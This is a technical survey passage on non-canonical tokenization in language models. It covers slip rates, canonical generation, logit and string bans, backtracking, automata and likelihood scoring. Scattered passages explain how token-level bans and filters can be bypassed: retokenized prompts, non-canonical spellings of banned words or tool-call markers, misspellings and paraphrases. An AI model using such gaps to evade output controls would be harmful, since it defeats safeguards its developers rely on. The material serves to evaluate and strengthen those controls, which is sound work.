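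Commercial models also write non-canonical sequences. Chatzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The last three return only a text and a token count, so a non-canonical sequence is detectable only if it changes the count. On the German tasks, every model except Gemini produced the same text with different token counts at least once, and Gemini wrote a few outputs (under 1%) whose length didn't match the canonical encoding. GPT-5 mini produced detectable non-canonical outputs for at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts. Each prompt had 100 attempts, so this percentage is a poor guide to the chance that any one output is non-canonical.

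### Whether a slip spreads

A model that has written a word in non-canonical tokens tends to do it again. Chatzi and colleagues looked at longer German translations by GPT-4o mini, and at words in them that the model first wrote non-canonically and then repeated. In 88% of cases, every later occurrence had the same non-canonical tokens. In 10%, all the later occurrences were canonical, and the remaining 2% were mixed. The repetition looks more like copying from the earlier text than a fixed preference for one split of a word, because Chatzi and colleagues also found pairs of similar translations in which one used the canonical tokens for a word throughout and the other used a non-canonical split throughout.

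Non-canonical prompts don't seem to have this effect. Zheng and colleagues observed that instruction-tuned models reply in canonical tokens even when the whole prompt is non-canonical. The two findings are compatible if a model copies particular words from its own recent text but doesn't pick up a general style of tokenization from the user. That would fit the experiments in the previous section, where instruction-tuned models answered garbled-looking requests in fluent English. A safety control that reads output tokens may therefore receive a canonical answer to a retokenized prompt or a non-canonical answer to a normal one.

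### Do larger models slip less?

Commenters in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about this, and the published measurements don't settle it. The best evidence that larger models write fewer non-canonical outputs comes from the two Qwen3 models in Dong and Qin's test, which belong to the same generation. Across the three settings, the 1.7B model wrote 12 non-canonical outputs out of 6,144 and the 8B model wrote one. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote 193, but it is also an older model, so size may not be the only reason.

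Results from Vieira and colleagues show no such trend. They sampled texts from models without a prompt and estimated C, the share of texts that are entirely canonical. They report C indirectly, as how much better a model predicts real text if it never writes non-canonical sequences, an improvement of −log₂ C bits per text. For Llama-3.1-8B the improvement is 1.4 bits, so C is 2⁻¹·⁴, or about 38%. The same calculation gives about 35% for Llama-3.2-1B and 55% for Llama-3.2-3B. For GPT-2, with texts limited to 1,024 tokens, it gives about a quarter for the small and medium versions and 43% for the large one.

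By this estimate, more than half of the texts that Llama-3.1-8B writes without a prompt contain a slip, compared with well under 1% of its answers in Dong and Qin's test. Without a prompt, a model may produce code, tables or text in any language, and the sampler again drew from the full distribution. Several of the Llama models' most frequent slips involve unusual space characters or tabs. Some of these may be false alarms, because the test Vieira and colleagues used is imperfect around whitespace.

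Larger models may well write fewer non-canonical sequences on ordinary tasks, but these results suggest that model size matters less than the kind of text and the sampler. None of the studies covers the strongest current models.

### Training that raises the rate

Developers can also train a model to write non-canonical sequences, deliberately or not. Some training methods randomly vary how the text is tokenized. Wolf and colleagues prove that if this variation includes the tokens the model has to predict, the best possible model reproduces it in its own output. If only the prompt's tokenization varies, the best possible model still writes canonical text. They also trained models on targets with varied tokenization and measured higher rates of non-canonical output.

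*FragToken* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) showed that fine-tuning can make models persistently write non-canonical sequences. On ordinary prompts, the four fine-tuned models used on average about 2 to 2.5 times as many tokens as the canonical encoding of the same answers, with only a small loss of accuracy.

### Canonical generation

Software can prevent slips altogether by blocking them as the model writes. Vieira and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues proposed this method independently, within days of each other in 2025. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would make the output non-canonical to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to one again. If s is the output so far and p(t) is the model's probability for the next token t, the new probability is

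p′(t) = p(t) / Z if s followed by t is canonical, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If the blocked tokens had 2% of the probability, each allowed token's share is divided by 0.98.

The program needs a fast way to tell which tokens to block. For byte-pair encoding, Vieira and colleagues found a way to check a candidate against the last token without running the tokenizer. The check looks for a merge that crosses the boundary between the two tokens and that the tokenizer would have made first.

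For example, the merge list for the small vocabulary from the first section joins `a` with `t`, then `c` with `at`, then `_` with `cat`, and finally `_` with `c`. Suppose the output ends in `_c` and the candidate is `at`.

1. List the pieces that end at the right edge of the last token. For `_c`, these are `_c` itself and `c`.
2. List the pieces that begin at the left edge of the candidate. For `at`, these are `at` itself and `a`.
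3. Look for a merge that joins a piece from the first list to a piece from the second. There is one, `c` with `at`, and it is second in the merge list.
4. Compare it with the merges that built the two tokens. The tokenizer joins `_` with `c` only at the fourth merge, so it would already have joined `c` with `at` by then. The pair is non-canonical, and the program blocks `at`.

If there is no such earlier merge, the pair is canonical. When two overlapping merges have the same rank, the left one goes first. The check is quick because a token has only a few pieces along each edge.

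Real tokenizers complicate this because they cut text into chunks before merging. In GPT-2, two newlines in a row are one token at the end of a text but two tokens if a word follows them. Whether two newline tokens are canonical therefore depends on text that the model hasn't written yet. Vieira and colleagues handled such cases by running their check on ordinary text and exempting each pair it wrongly rejected. These exemptions occasionally let a non-canonical pair through.

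Canonical generation can also force a model to write unlikely text. In the small vocabulary, a model that has written `_c` can no longer write `_cat`. The program blocks `at`, and if the model writes `a` instead, the program blocks `t` next. The model has to continue with different text, even if every alternative is unlikely. Vieira and colleagues describe a stricter method that avoids this by discarding any non-canonical output and starting again. It preserves the relative probabilities of canonical outputs exactly, but it needs 1/C attempts on average, which is slow when non-canonical outputs are common.

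### Effects on likelihood, quality and speed

Both methods improve a model's predictions slightly. Vieira and colleagues tested them on held-out newspaper text (the Penn Treebank) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText). The table gives the average log-loss in bits per text, where lower is better.

| Model and test text | Ordinary model | Blocking at each step | Discarding whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
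| GPT-2 small, newspaper | 201.0 | 200.7 | 199.1 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, newspaper | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wikipedia | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

The gains are at most about 1% across all six models. Neither method can make these scores worse, because the test text is canonical and both methods only move probability towards canonical sequences. The gain nearly disappeared in models fine-tuned on similar text. Two GPT-2 models with blocking built into their training scored at most 0.3 bits better than the same models with ordinary fine-tuning.

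Chatzi and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers token sequences, not the text itself. An ordinary model can also produce a text through its non-canonical tokenizations, and blocking them removes that part of the text's probability. So they tested writing quality directly. They took outputs that had become non-canonical, went back to the point where each first did so, and generated ten continuations with blocking and ten without. The table gives the German results on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

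| Task and measure | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B, canonical | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, quality score | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spelling, closeness to the original | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Rephrasing, similarity of meaning | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Maths, accuracy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Most of the differences are within the margin of error, but nearly all show canonical generation scoring lower. Chatzi and colleagues accept that it does slightly worse and attribute this to the dead ends. Across all the languages, the largest drop was in Llama's Portuguese spelling correction, from 0.81 to 0.72, and no other exceeded 0.04. The average loss in use would be much smaller, because the comparison includes only outputs with a slip. About 6% of Llama's German translations had one, so a loss of 0.02 on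 those lowers the average over all translations by roughly 0.001.

The method adds little time to generation because the program rarely has to check more than one token per step. Chatzi and colleagues add random noise to each token's log-probability, chosen so that picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to ordinary sampling. The program checks the top token and moves on to the next only if the first would make the output non-canonical. Generation took 0.018 to 0.022 seconds per token without the method and 0.018 to 0.023 seconds with it.

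## Banning words by blocking tokens

Developers can stop a model from writing a token by lowering that token's score before the model picks the next one. This works reliably for a single token but less well for a word, because other tokens can spell the same word. Checking the generated text for the word blocks those spellings too, but usually makes generation slower or the text less fluent. The model can still express the same meaning in other words.

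### How a logit ban works

At each step, a model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A logit ban lowers a token's score so far that the sampler never or almost never picks it. OpenAI's interface, for example, lets developers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token ID. Adding −100 multiplies exp(zᵢ) by e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Other programs set the logit to minus infinity, which makes the probability exactly zero. In both cases, the other tokens' probabilities scale up so that all probabilities still sum to one.

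OpenAI acknowledges on its help page *Using logit bias to alter token probability with the OpenAI API* that a model can still write a banned word with different capitalization or "as a sequence of other tokens".

### A worked example

Take the small vocabulary from the first section, with the tokens `_`, `c`, `a`, `t`, `_c`, `at`, `cat` and `_cat`, plus enough others to write ordinary text. Suppose a model is about to write the next word of a sentence, and its probabilities are 0.60 for `_cat`, 0.01 for `_c` and 0.005 for `_`. After `_c` it would write `at` with probability 0.9, and after `_` it would write `cat` with probability 0.8. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores the three longer spellings.)

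A developer now bans `_cat`. The other tokens had a combined probability of 0.40, so each becomes 1/0.40 = 2.5 times as likely.

| Tokens | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| `_cat` | 60% | 0% |
| `_c`, `at` | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% | 0.025 × 0.9 = 2.25% |
| `_`, `cat` | 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.4% | 0.0125 × 0.8 = 1% |
| Total for the word | 61.3% | 3.25% |

The ban removes about 95% of the word's probability. The remaining probability is all on non-canonical tokenizations, which are more likely than they were before the ban.

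In general, if the blocked token had probability p and the model would have written the word in other tokens with probability q, the word still appears with probability q / (1 − p). A ban is therefore weakest where the model is most likely to write the word. If `_cat` had started at 0.98 instead of 0.60, with the same probabilities for `_c` and `_`, the word would still appear 0.013 / 0.02 = 65% of the time. `_c` would rise to 50% and become the most likely token, so even a program that always takes the top token would write "cat".

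These numbers probably overstate the problem for ordinary English. In the example, about 2% of the word's occurrences are non-canonical before the ban, whereas Dong and Qin found that fewer than 0.1% of tokens in English maths answers changed on re-encoding. But they measured models without a ban, and a ban multiplies the small probability of the other spellings.

### Blocking more tokens

An obvious response is to block more of the tokens that can spell the word, starting with its ordinary variants. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of bans that rely on instructions alone, defines up to eight forms of a word: as given, in lower case, capitalized and in upper case, each with and without a leading space. Each form is a different string with its own canonical tokens. The study measures how likely a model is to write a word by adding up the probabilities of these canonical sequences,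 so the total leaves out every non-canonical tokenization.

OpenAI's example code blocks a word with and without a leading space. In the worked example, that means blocking `_cat` and `cat`. Blocking `cat` also prevents the tokenization `_`, `cat`, but `_c`, `at` still has a probability of 2.25%.

Many words are split into several tokens, so there is no single token to block. For these, the serving program vLLM has a `bad_words` option. It encodes each listed word and blocks the last token only when the earlier ones have just appeared. If "dictionaries" is banned and encoded as `_diction`, `aries`, the model can still use `aries` after anything else. This avoids most of the harm to other words, but it blocks only the token sequences that the tokenizer produces, so the model can still write a banned word using a different sequence.

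The option can even miss a canonical sequence. vLLM encodes each word with and without a leading space, but it keeps the version with the space only if it has the same number of tokens as the other version and starts with a different token. If a word takes two tokens on its own and one token after a space, vLLM blocks only the two-token version. The model can then write the word normally in the middle of a sentence.

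Listing every tokenization is feasible only for short words. The alternative is to block enough tokens in every context that the banned word cannot be produced, which necessarily affects other words. Any word can be tokenized as single characters, so a complete ban of this kind has to block at least one of those single-character tokens.

In the eight-token vocabulary, the developer could block every token that can start the word: `_cat`, `_c` and `_`. None of the remaining tokens contains a space, so the model could no longer start a new word. Blocking every token that can end the word (`_cat`, `cat`, `at` and `t`) would leave no way to write the letter "t". A real vocabulary has thousands of longer tokens that contain the same characters, so blocking tokens does less damage, but it still affects other words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush et al., 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits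 "catatonic" into `cat` and `atonic`. A developer who bans the word by blocking `cat` also bans every other word that starts with that token.

Blocking tokens in the middle of a word is especially harmful. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) blocked a model's two most likely tokens, either at the start of each word or only at later positions within words. On 100 school maths problems, blocking within words reduced accuracy to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B still solved 81% when the block applied at word starts, where the model could usually choose another word. This test is harsher than a normal ban because it repeatedly removes the model's most likely tokens, but it suggests that blocking a word does less harm than blocking the fragments needed to finish one.

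Even blocking at word starts fails when the model has no other word to choose. In the same study, almost every model scored zero on Python programming problems, because programs need keywords such as "return" that have no synonyms.

### Searching the text and going back

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove overused phrases from creative writing, such as "voice barely above a whisper". They compared token bans with a program that searches the decoded text for the banned patterns. When it finds one, it returns to the point where the pattern began and makes the model choose again. This is called backtracking, and it works as follows:

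1. Generate a token, and keep a record of the probabilities at each position.
2. Search the text so far for any banned word, phrase or more general pattern.
3. If there is a match, go back to the token where it starts and lower that token's probability at that position.
4. Choose again from the adjusted probabilities, leaving out tokens that are very unlikely compared with the top one, and continue from there.

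The search matches text, so it finds "cat" whether the model wrote `_cat` or `_c`, `at`. In the second case, the program goes back and lowers the probability of `_c` at that position. If the model then writes `_cat`, the program goes back again and lowers that token's probability too. Both tokens keep their normal probabilities at other positions, so the model can still start other words with `_c`.

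Token bans produced much worse writing than backtracking. Paech and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns and had another model rate the writing out of 100. They describe token bans as unusable at 2,000 patterns. At 8,000, the score fell to 28, from 67.8 with no ban, and the text was incoherent, with severe repetition and spelling errors. One reason is that a token ban acts on the first token of a pattern, so banning a phrase that starts with a common word blocks that word everywhere. Thousands of such bans remove much of the ordinary vocabulary. Backtracking suppressed every listed pattern, and the writing scored slightly higher than with no ban.

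Backtracking is slow, however, because the program discards and regenerates text, sometimes hundreds of times in one output. It reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Few applications need such long lists, and the researchers' faster implementation wastes work by checking the text only after generating a whole chunk.

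The program can also allow a banned word when the model has no good alternative. The developer sets a strength s between 0 and 1, and step 3 multiplies the token's probability by 10⁻¹⁰ˢ. Suppose the banned word is "tapestry", s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. At some point, the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. The program then does the following:

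- It multiplies 0.99 by 10⁻², which gives 0.0099.
- It compares the alternatives with this new value. "Mural" has only about 5% of the probability of "Tapestry", below the 10% threshold in this example, so the program discards it.
- It picks "Tapestry" again, the only candidate left, and ignores the violation from then on to avoid an endless loop.

With s at 0.4, the program removed about 90% of the banned patterns from normal writing but allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them. This setting suits a ban on clichés but would be a poor default for a safety control, because it allows the forbidden text when a user requests it and the model is most likely to write it. Setting s to 1 makes the ban effectively absolute.

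Developers can recover the lost speed by training the model on the program's corrections. Paech and colleagues recorded each position where the program had made a correction, and trained the model to prefer alternative tokens there over the first token of the banned pattern. This removed 92% of the patterns on the 2,000-item list and 83% on the 8,000-item list, with almost no loss of quality. The trained model needs no backtracking, but it still writes some of the banned patterns.

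### Prompts, bans and steering in a game of Taboo

A direct comparison of several methods comes from Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*. In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using a list of forbidden words, and others try to guess it. The researchers used 194 Italian cards and asked models for descriptions of up to 30 words. They tested four ways to keep the forbidden words out:

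- **Prompting.** The prompt listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
- **Stem-based token bans.** Before the model started, a program reduced each forbidden word to its stem, the part that its different forms share. It then blocked every token that begins with the stem or that the stem begins with.
- **Backtracking.** The program waited for each word to finish and compared its stem with the forbidden ones. If they matched, it went back and blocked the word's first token at that position.
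- **Steering.** Instead of blocking tokens, the program changed the model's hidden states to move them away from the forbidden concepts.

For steering, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, each ideally representing one concept. They gave the model the Italian for "the forbidden word is" followed by the word, and picked the feature that responded most strongly. During generation, they pushed the hidden state at layer 29 of 34 away from the average direction of the chosen features.

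The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4B. A description complies if it contains no forbidden word, no related form and no mention of the target.

| Method | Complies | Contains a forbidden word | Contains only a related form | Mentions the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 52.1% | 12.3% | 1.5% |
| Prompting | 91.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Stem-based token bans | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
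| Backtracking | 96.4% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Steering | 55.7% | 31.4% | 11.9% | 1.0% |

Both kinds of ban blocked every forbidden word. Their only failures were descriptions that mentioned the target, which neither ban covered, so the gap between 98.5% and 96.4% doesn't show that token bans block words better than backtracking does.

The token ban succeeded because it was so broad. Any tokenization of a word has to start with a token that matches the beginning of the word, so blocking all such tokens also blocks the non-canonical tokenizations. The program blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the", and the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words such as "larghezza" (width). The model can evidently still write short descriptions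 under such a ban, but the Antislop results suggest that the method would fail with longer lists and longer texts.

The results for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, were less clear. When it reasoned before answering, it complied on 97.4% of cards with prompting, 92.3% with token bans and 87.1% with backtracking. The bans did worse mainly because the model mentioned the target more often, in 7.7% of descriptions with token bans and 12.4% with backtracking, compared with 2.1% with prompting. Backtracking also let a forbidden word through in 1% of cases. Without reasoning, the model complied on 72.2% of cards with prompting and about 82% with either ban. A ban may therefore add little when a capable model already follows the instruction well, and it can push the model towards another unwanted word.

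Steering was much weaker than the other methods, though better than no restriction. The reported 55.7% may overstate its effectiveness. In the sample read by humans, about 45% of the steered descriptions switched to another language, most often English, French or Spanish, where a check for Italian words would find few violations. Steering acts on hidden states, so it doesn't depend on how the model spells a word, but here it didn't reliably suppress the ordinary spelling. Steering a model towards refusal is a different use of the method, with its own evidence.

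### Automata that track the text

A program can also block tokens based on the text so far, which covers every tokenization of a banned string without backtracking. It uses a finite-state automaton, which reads one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For `_cat`, the state records only how much of the string the text currently ends with. Before each generation step, the program runs every token's characters through the automaton from its current state and blocks any token that would complete the string.

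For the eight-token vocabulary, this gives four states:

| The text so far ends in | Blocked as the next token |
|---|---|
| `_ca` | `t`, `_cat` |
| `_c` | `at`, `_cat` |
| `_` | `cat`, `_cat` |
| Anything else | `_cat` |

These blocks stop all six tokenizations of `_cat` but leave `at` and `cat` available wherever they would not complete the string. The number of states grows with the number of characters in the forbidden string, while the number of its tokenizations grows exponentially.

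Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, worked out the general method. They start with an automaton that reads characters, then build a transducer, an automaton that also produces output, to convert tokens into their characters. Feeding the transducer's output into the first automaton gives a combined automaton that reads tokens, and they prove that it accepts a token sequence only if the decoded text is allowed. They wanted models to write valid data formats such as JSON, but the method also works for bans, because an automaton can describe all the texts that do not contain a given string.

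This is much faster than backtracking. Koo and colleagues report that building an automaton takes a few milliseconds or less and applying it takes a few microseconds per token. Their method slows down in states where almost every token is allowed, as is normal with a ban, so they compute the list of allowed tokens for those states in advance.

An automaton can leave the model in the same kind of dead end as canonical generation. After `_c`, the model has to continue with some other word that starts with "c", whereas backtracking would let it reconsider the `_c`. The automaton in the table also forbids "cats" and "category". To ban only the whole word, it would have to check the character after "cat" and block any that ends the word. But then a model that has written `_cat` has to turn it into a longer word, even if no suitable one exists. *Semantic Gravity Wells* also counts only the whole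 word as a use, so "Paris" counts and "Parisian" does not.

These automata account for non-canonical token sequences but do not prevent them. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, likewise allow any token whose characters fit the permitted text, even if the tokenizer would have chosen a different one. They note that developers can add a rule enforcing canonical tokenization. A word ban does not need this rule because the automaton already blocks every tokenization of the banned word.

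Current software supports both kinds of ban. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* documents one format that accepts any text except listed strings and another that accepts any tokens except listed ones. XGrammar is one of the main programs that vLLM uses to constrain output, so developers do not have to build the automata themselves, but they do have to choose the right format. XGrammar can automatically exclude the marker that ends a section, but *Advanced Topics of Structural Tag* explains that this works only if the marker and the format are both defined as strings or both as tokens.

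The choice between banning tokens and banning strings matters when developers use a ban to control what a model can do. Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for serving models, can stop a model from calling external tools by banning the special token that opens a tool call, according to NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*. If the software that detects tool calls searches the decoded text, a model could in principle spell out the same marker in ordinary tokens. A string ban would prevent this. Another version of the page, *Structural Tag*, describes excluding strings instead of tokens.

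Blocking the marker does not remove the model's tendency to attempt tool calls. NVIDIA warns that if the prompt still describes the tools, the answers may contain awkward phrasing or fragments that look like tool calls. By default, Dynamo removes the tool descriptions from the prompt, which usually gives cleaner answers.

### What string bans do not cover

A string ban can guarantee that a particular sequence of characters never appears, but it has no effect on a different string with the same meaning. *LLM Censorship* (2023) points out that misspellings get past simple word filters and often keep the harmful meaning. Models can also get around a ban without a user's help. In tests of machine translation, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), whom Paech and colleagues cite, found that models sometimes avoided a ban through small spelling changes or closely related word forms. Matching stems catches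 many of the related forms, but the developer has to anticipate the misspellings.

Synonyms and paraphrases are even harder to block. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer bans "pot" in a sentence about making soup, and the model may write "saucepan" instead. In Taboo, players have to convey a meaning despite such a ban. When Candussio and colleagues gave the models' descriptions to human readers, the readers guessed the target from 38% of those written under token bans or backtracking and from 23% of those written with prompting alone. The sample was small, but there is no sign that bans made the descriptions less informative. A ban on the names of dangerous chemicals could similarly keep the names out of an answer and leave the instructions intact.

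One way to cover all of these cases is to list what the model may write instead of what it may not. *LLM Censorship* proposes limiting outputs to a small set of approved templates. Xu and Bouyarmane built their automaton for choices from a fixed list and tested it with up to 100,000 entries. The model can then write only what is on the list, whichever tokens it uses, so misspellings and paraphrases are excluded. This works for tasks such as choosing a tool or assigning a medical code, but it rules out free-form writing.

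## Scoring text by its probability

Developers and researchers usually use only a text's canonical tokens to calculate the probability that a model will write it. The result is close enough for most purposes when the text is ordinary prose, but it can be thousands of times too low for a rare word. The error can be even larger when a prompt stops partway through what would normally be a single token.

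### Uses of likelihood

To score a text, a program feeds the text's tokens to the model and multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each one. The product is tiny for any long text, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so perplexity is often used to compare models.

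Many multiple-choice tests also rely on likelihood. The test program scores how probable each answer option is after the question and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. To check whether a model has memorized a passage, researchers test whether the passage is far more probable than similar text the model can't have seen, or whether the model continues the passage word for word from its opening. Some developers also filter out prompts with very high perplexity, because automatically generated attack strings often look like gibberish.

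### What the canonical score leaves out

A model can write a text x through any of its tokenizations t, so the probability of the text is the sum

P(x) = Σ P(t), over all tokenizations t of x.

This sum is the marginal likelihood. No term in it is negative, so the canonical term alone can never exceed the total, and the canonical score is a lower bound. The size of the error follows from the definition of conditional probability. If P(canonical | x) is the share of the text's probability that belongs to the canonical tokenization, then

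P(canonical) = P(x) × P(canonical | x), and therefore

−log P(canonical) = −log P(x) + [−log P(canonical | x)].

The term in brackets is the error. In the previous section's example, the model wrote "cat" with a total probability of 61.3% before the ban, and the canonical token accounted for 60 percentage points of that. The canonical share is 60/61.3, or 97.9%, so the error is 0.02 nats.

If the canonical tokenization has a 0.95 share of the text's probability, the error is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, which makes the score 5% too low. The error is much larger for "Hypnopaturist", an invented word from *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* by Geh and colleagues. The tokenizer of Gemma, a Google model, splits it into `Hyp`, `nop`, `atu`, `rist`. This canonical split has only about 0.04% of the word's probability, while `Hyp`, `no`, `patu`, `rist` has 99.48%. The error is −ln 0.0004,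 or about 7.8 nats, so the canonical score is 2,500 times too low. The error can also be large for real words. For "tongueless", Gemma gives 47.4% of the probability to the canonical `_tong`, `uel`, `ess` and 51.8% to `_tongue`, `less`.

In a 500-token article, an error of 7.8 nats averages 0.016 nats per token and raises the perplexity by only 1.6%, but in a multiple-choice test it can change the answer. Suppose the true log-probabilities of two options are −10 and −12. If the first option contains a word like "Hypnopaturist", its canonical score is −17.8, so the program picks the second.

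### How large the gap is in practice

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that canonical scoring mixes up the quality of the language model with the quality of its tokenizer. A tokenizer may split an unfamiliar word badly, and the model then gets a poor score for a token sequence it would be unlikely to generate.

Researchers trained models on English and German news and estimated the marginal likelihood of several kinds of text from 128 tokenizations of each document. They calculated perplexity per word because different tokenizations have different numbers of tokens. Summing over tokenizations improved perplexity by about 0.3% in English on news like the training data. The improvement reached 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers, which differed from the training data.

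In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) tested two pretrained models, GPT-2 and the multilingual BLOOM. The gap between scoring only a text's default tokenization and counting all its possible tokenizations was usually below 0.5% of the log-likelihood. It grew to between 1% and 2% for tweets, for GPT-2 on transcripts of speeches, and for BLOOM on Basque. The same transcripts gave a gap of only 0.23% with BLOOM, so the size of the gap depends on the model as well as the text.

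Rare words account for much of the gap. When Chirkova and colleagues sampled tokenizations of Wikipedia text with GPT-2, 90% of the words had a greater than 99.9% chance of getting their canonical tokens. For 0.7% of the words, including "semiaquatic" and "temnospondyls", the chance was below 50%.

These percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. The log-likelihood of a long text is a large number, so a half-percent difference in it can change the probability by a large factor. The last two columns of the table convert some of Chirkova and colleagues' results to a text of 1,000 characters.

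| Text and model | Relative gap | Gap per 1,000 characters | Canonical score too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, BLOOM | 0.10% | 0.8 bits | 1.7 |
| News, GPT-2 | 0.30% | 2.8 bits | 7 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 | 0.45% | 5.0 bits | 32 |
| Basque, BLOOM | 1.31% | 16.3 bits | about 80,000 |
| Speech transcripts, GPT-2 | 1.99% | 20.4 bits | about 1.4 million |

The percentage is the right figure for comparing models by perplexity, and by that measure the gap is small. Estimating how likely a model is to write a particular page of text requires the factor instead.

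GPT-2 and BLOOM are old models. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) has the newest measurement, which used Llama 2 and Gemma 3. It also found most of the probability on the canonical tokenization. Much of the rest was on sequences that differ from it only by one split token.

The results above appear to conflict with the rates at which models write non-canonical text. The canonical score of x is the probability that a model writes x in canonical tokens, so the canonical scores of all possible texts add up to the share of the model's outputs that are canonical. Vieira and colleagues point out that this total can be less than one. It also equals the average canonical share of the texts a model writes, which is below one half for Llama-3.1-8B without a prompt. The evaluations above mostly use edited prose rather than text the model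 wrote. Geh and colleagues also found a canonical share near 100% for their test strings, but it fell steadily as models wrote longer texts without a prompt, mostly because of code and languages other than English.

### Why the exact sum is hard

The recursion that counted the tokenizations of `_cat` in the first section doesn't work for probabilities, because it treats every route to a given position alike, while a model's next-token probabilities depend on all the earlier tokens. `_c` and `_`, `c` reach the same position in the word, but the model may give the next token different probabilities after each. A program would have to follow every route separately, and the abstract of Geh and colleagues' paper alone has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary.

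Geh and colleagues proved that no clever shortcut is likely to exist for all models. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as a text:

1. The text starts with copies of "abc". Each copy splits either into `a`, `bc` or into `ab`, `c`, so it can represent a variable that is true or false.
2. After these comes a run of the letter "d", one for each condition that the variables have to meet.
3. The model gives each `d` a high probability if the earlier splits satisfy its condition, and a very low one if they don't.
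4. The sum over all tokenizations then reveals how many combinations of true and false satisfy every condition.

Counting those combinations is a standard hard problem, so computing the sum is at least as hard. A similar construction shows that finding the single most likely tokenization is hard too. Both results apply to the worst case and don't rule out good estimates for ordinary models and texts.

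### Estimating the sum by sampling

The usual method is importance sampling. A program draws tokenizations of the text from some distribution Q that is easy to sample from, divides the model's probability for each by its probability under Q, and averages the results:

P(x) ≈ average of P(t) / Q(t), over tokenizations t drawn from Q.

The division corrects for how often Q picks each tokenization. The three tokenizations of "cat" from the previous section have probabilities of 0.60, 0.009 and 0.004. If Q picks them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the ratios are 0.75, 0.09 and 0.04. Their long-run average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.613, the correct total.

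The choice of Q determines how many samples the method needs. If Q matched the model's own distribution over tokenizations of the text, every ratio would equal P(x) and one sample would be enough. Chirkova and colleagues approximate this distribution one word at a time, having the model score up to 128 tokenizations of each word and then drawing one in proportion to its score. Geh and colleagues have the model generate the text token by token and block every token that doesn't match the text.

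A poor Q gives bad estimates. In Cao and Rimell's results for German web pages, the canonical perplexity was 194.0, and the true marginal perplexity can't be higher than that. Their simplest estimator gave 219.6, because it drew too few of the tokenizations to which the model assigns high probability. Always including the canonical tokenization and using the same split for every occurrence of a word brought the estimate down to 192.8.

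Importance sampling is correct on average, but a few rare, very large ratios can account for much of that average, so a typical estimate is too low. Pohl and colleagues tested this by computing a lower bound on the text's true probability. They summed the model's probabilities for every tokenization that splits one canonical token in two, plus a random selection of other short tokenizations, without repeats. Importance sampling fell below this bound more than half the time in every combination of model and dataset, and 83% of the time in the worst case. Their method is also faster, by a factor of up to 36 on question answering, because a model can score a finished sequence in one pass but has to generate a new one token by token.

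### Do the other tokenizations carry useful information?

Geh and colleagues had three small models answer multiple-choice questions, and compared canonical scoring with estimates of the marginal likelihood. The marginal estimates gave higher accuracy in eight of nine cases. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 33.1% for Llama 2 and from 16.6% to 22.3% for Mamba-130M.

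The gains don't show that the marginal likelihood is the better score, because they appeared while the researchers' estimates of it were still inaccurate. With enough samples, the estimates approached the canonical score, and the two methods would then have picked the same answers. The researchers also tuned the number of samples to maximize the gains. They conclude that the useful signal comes from giving non-canonical tokenizations extra weight. The largest gain still left accuracy on OpenBookQA at 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

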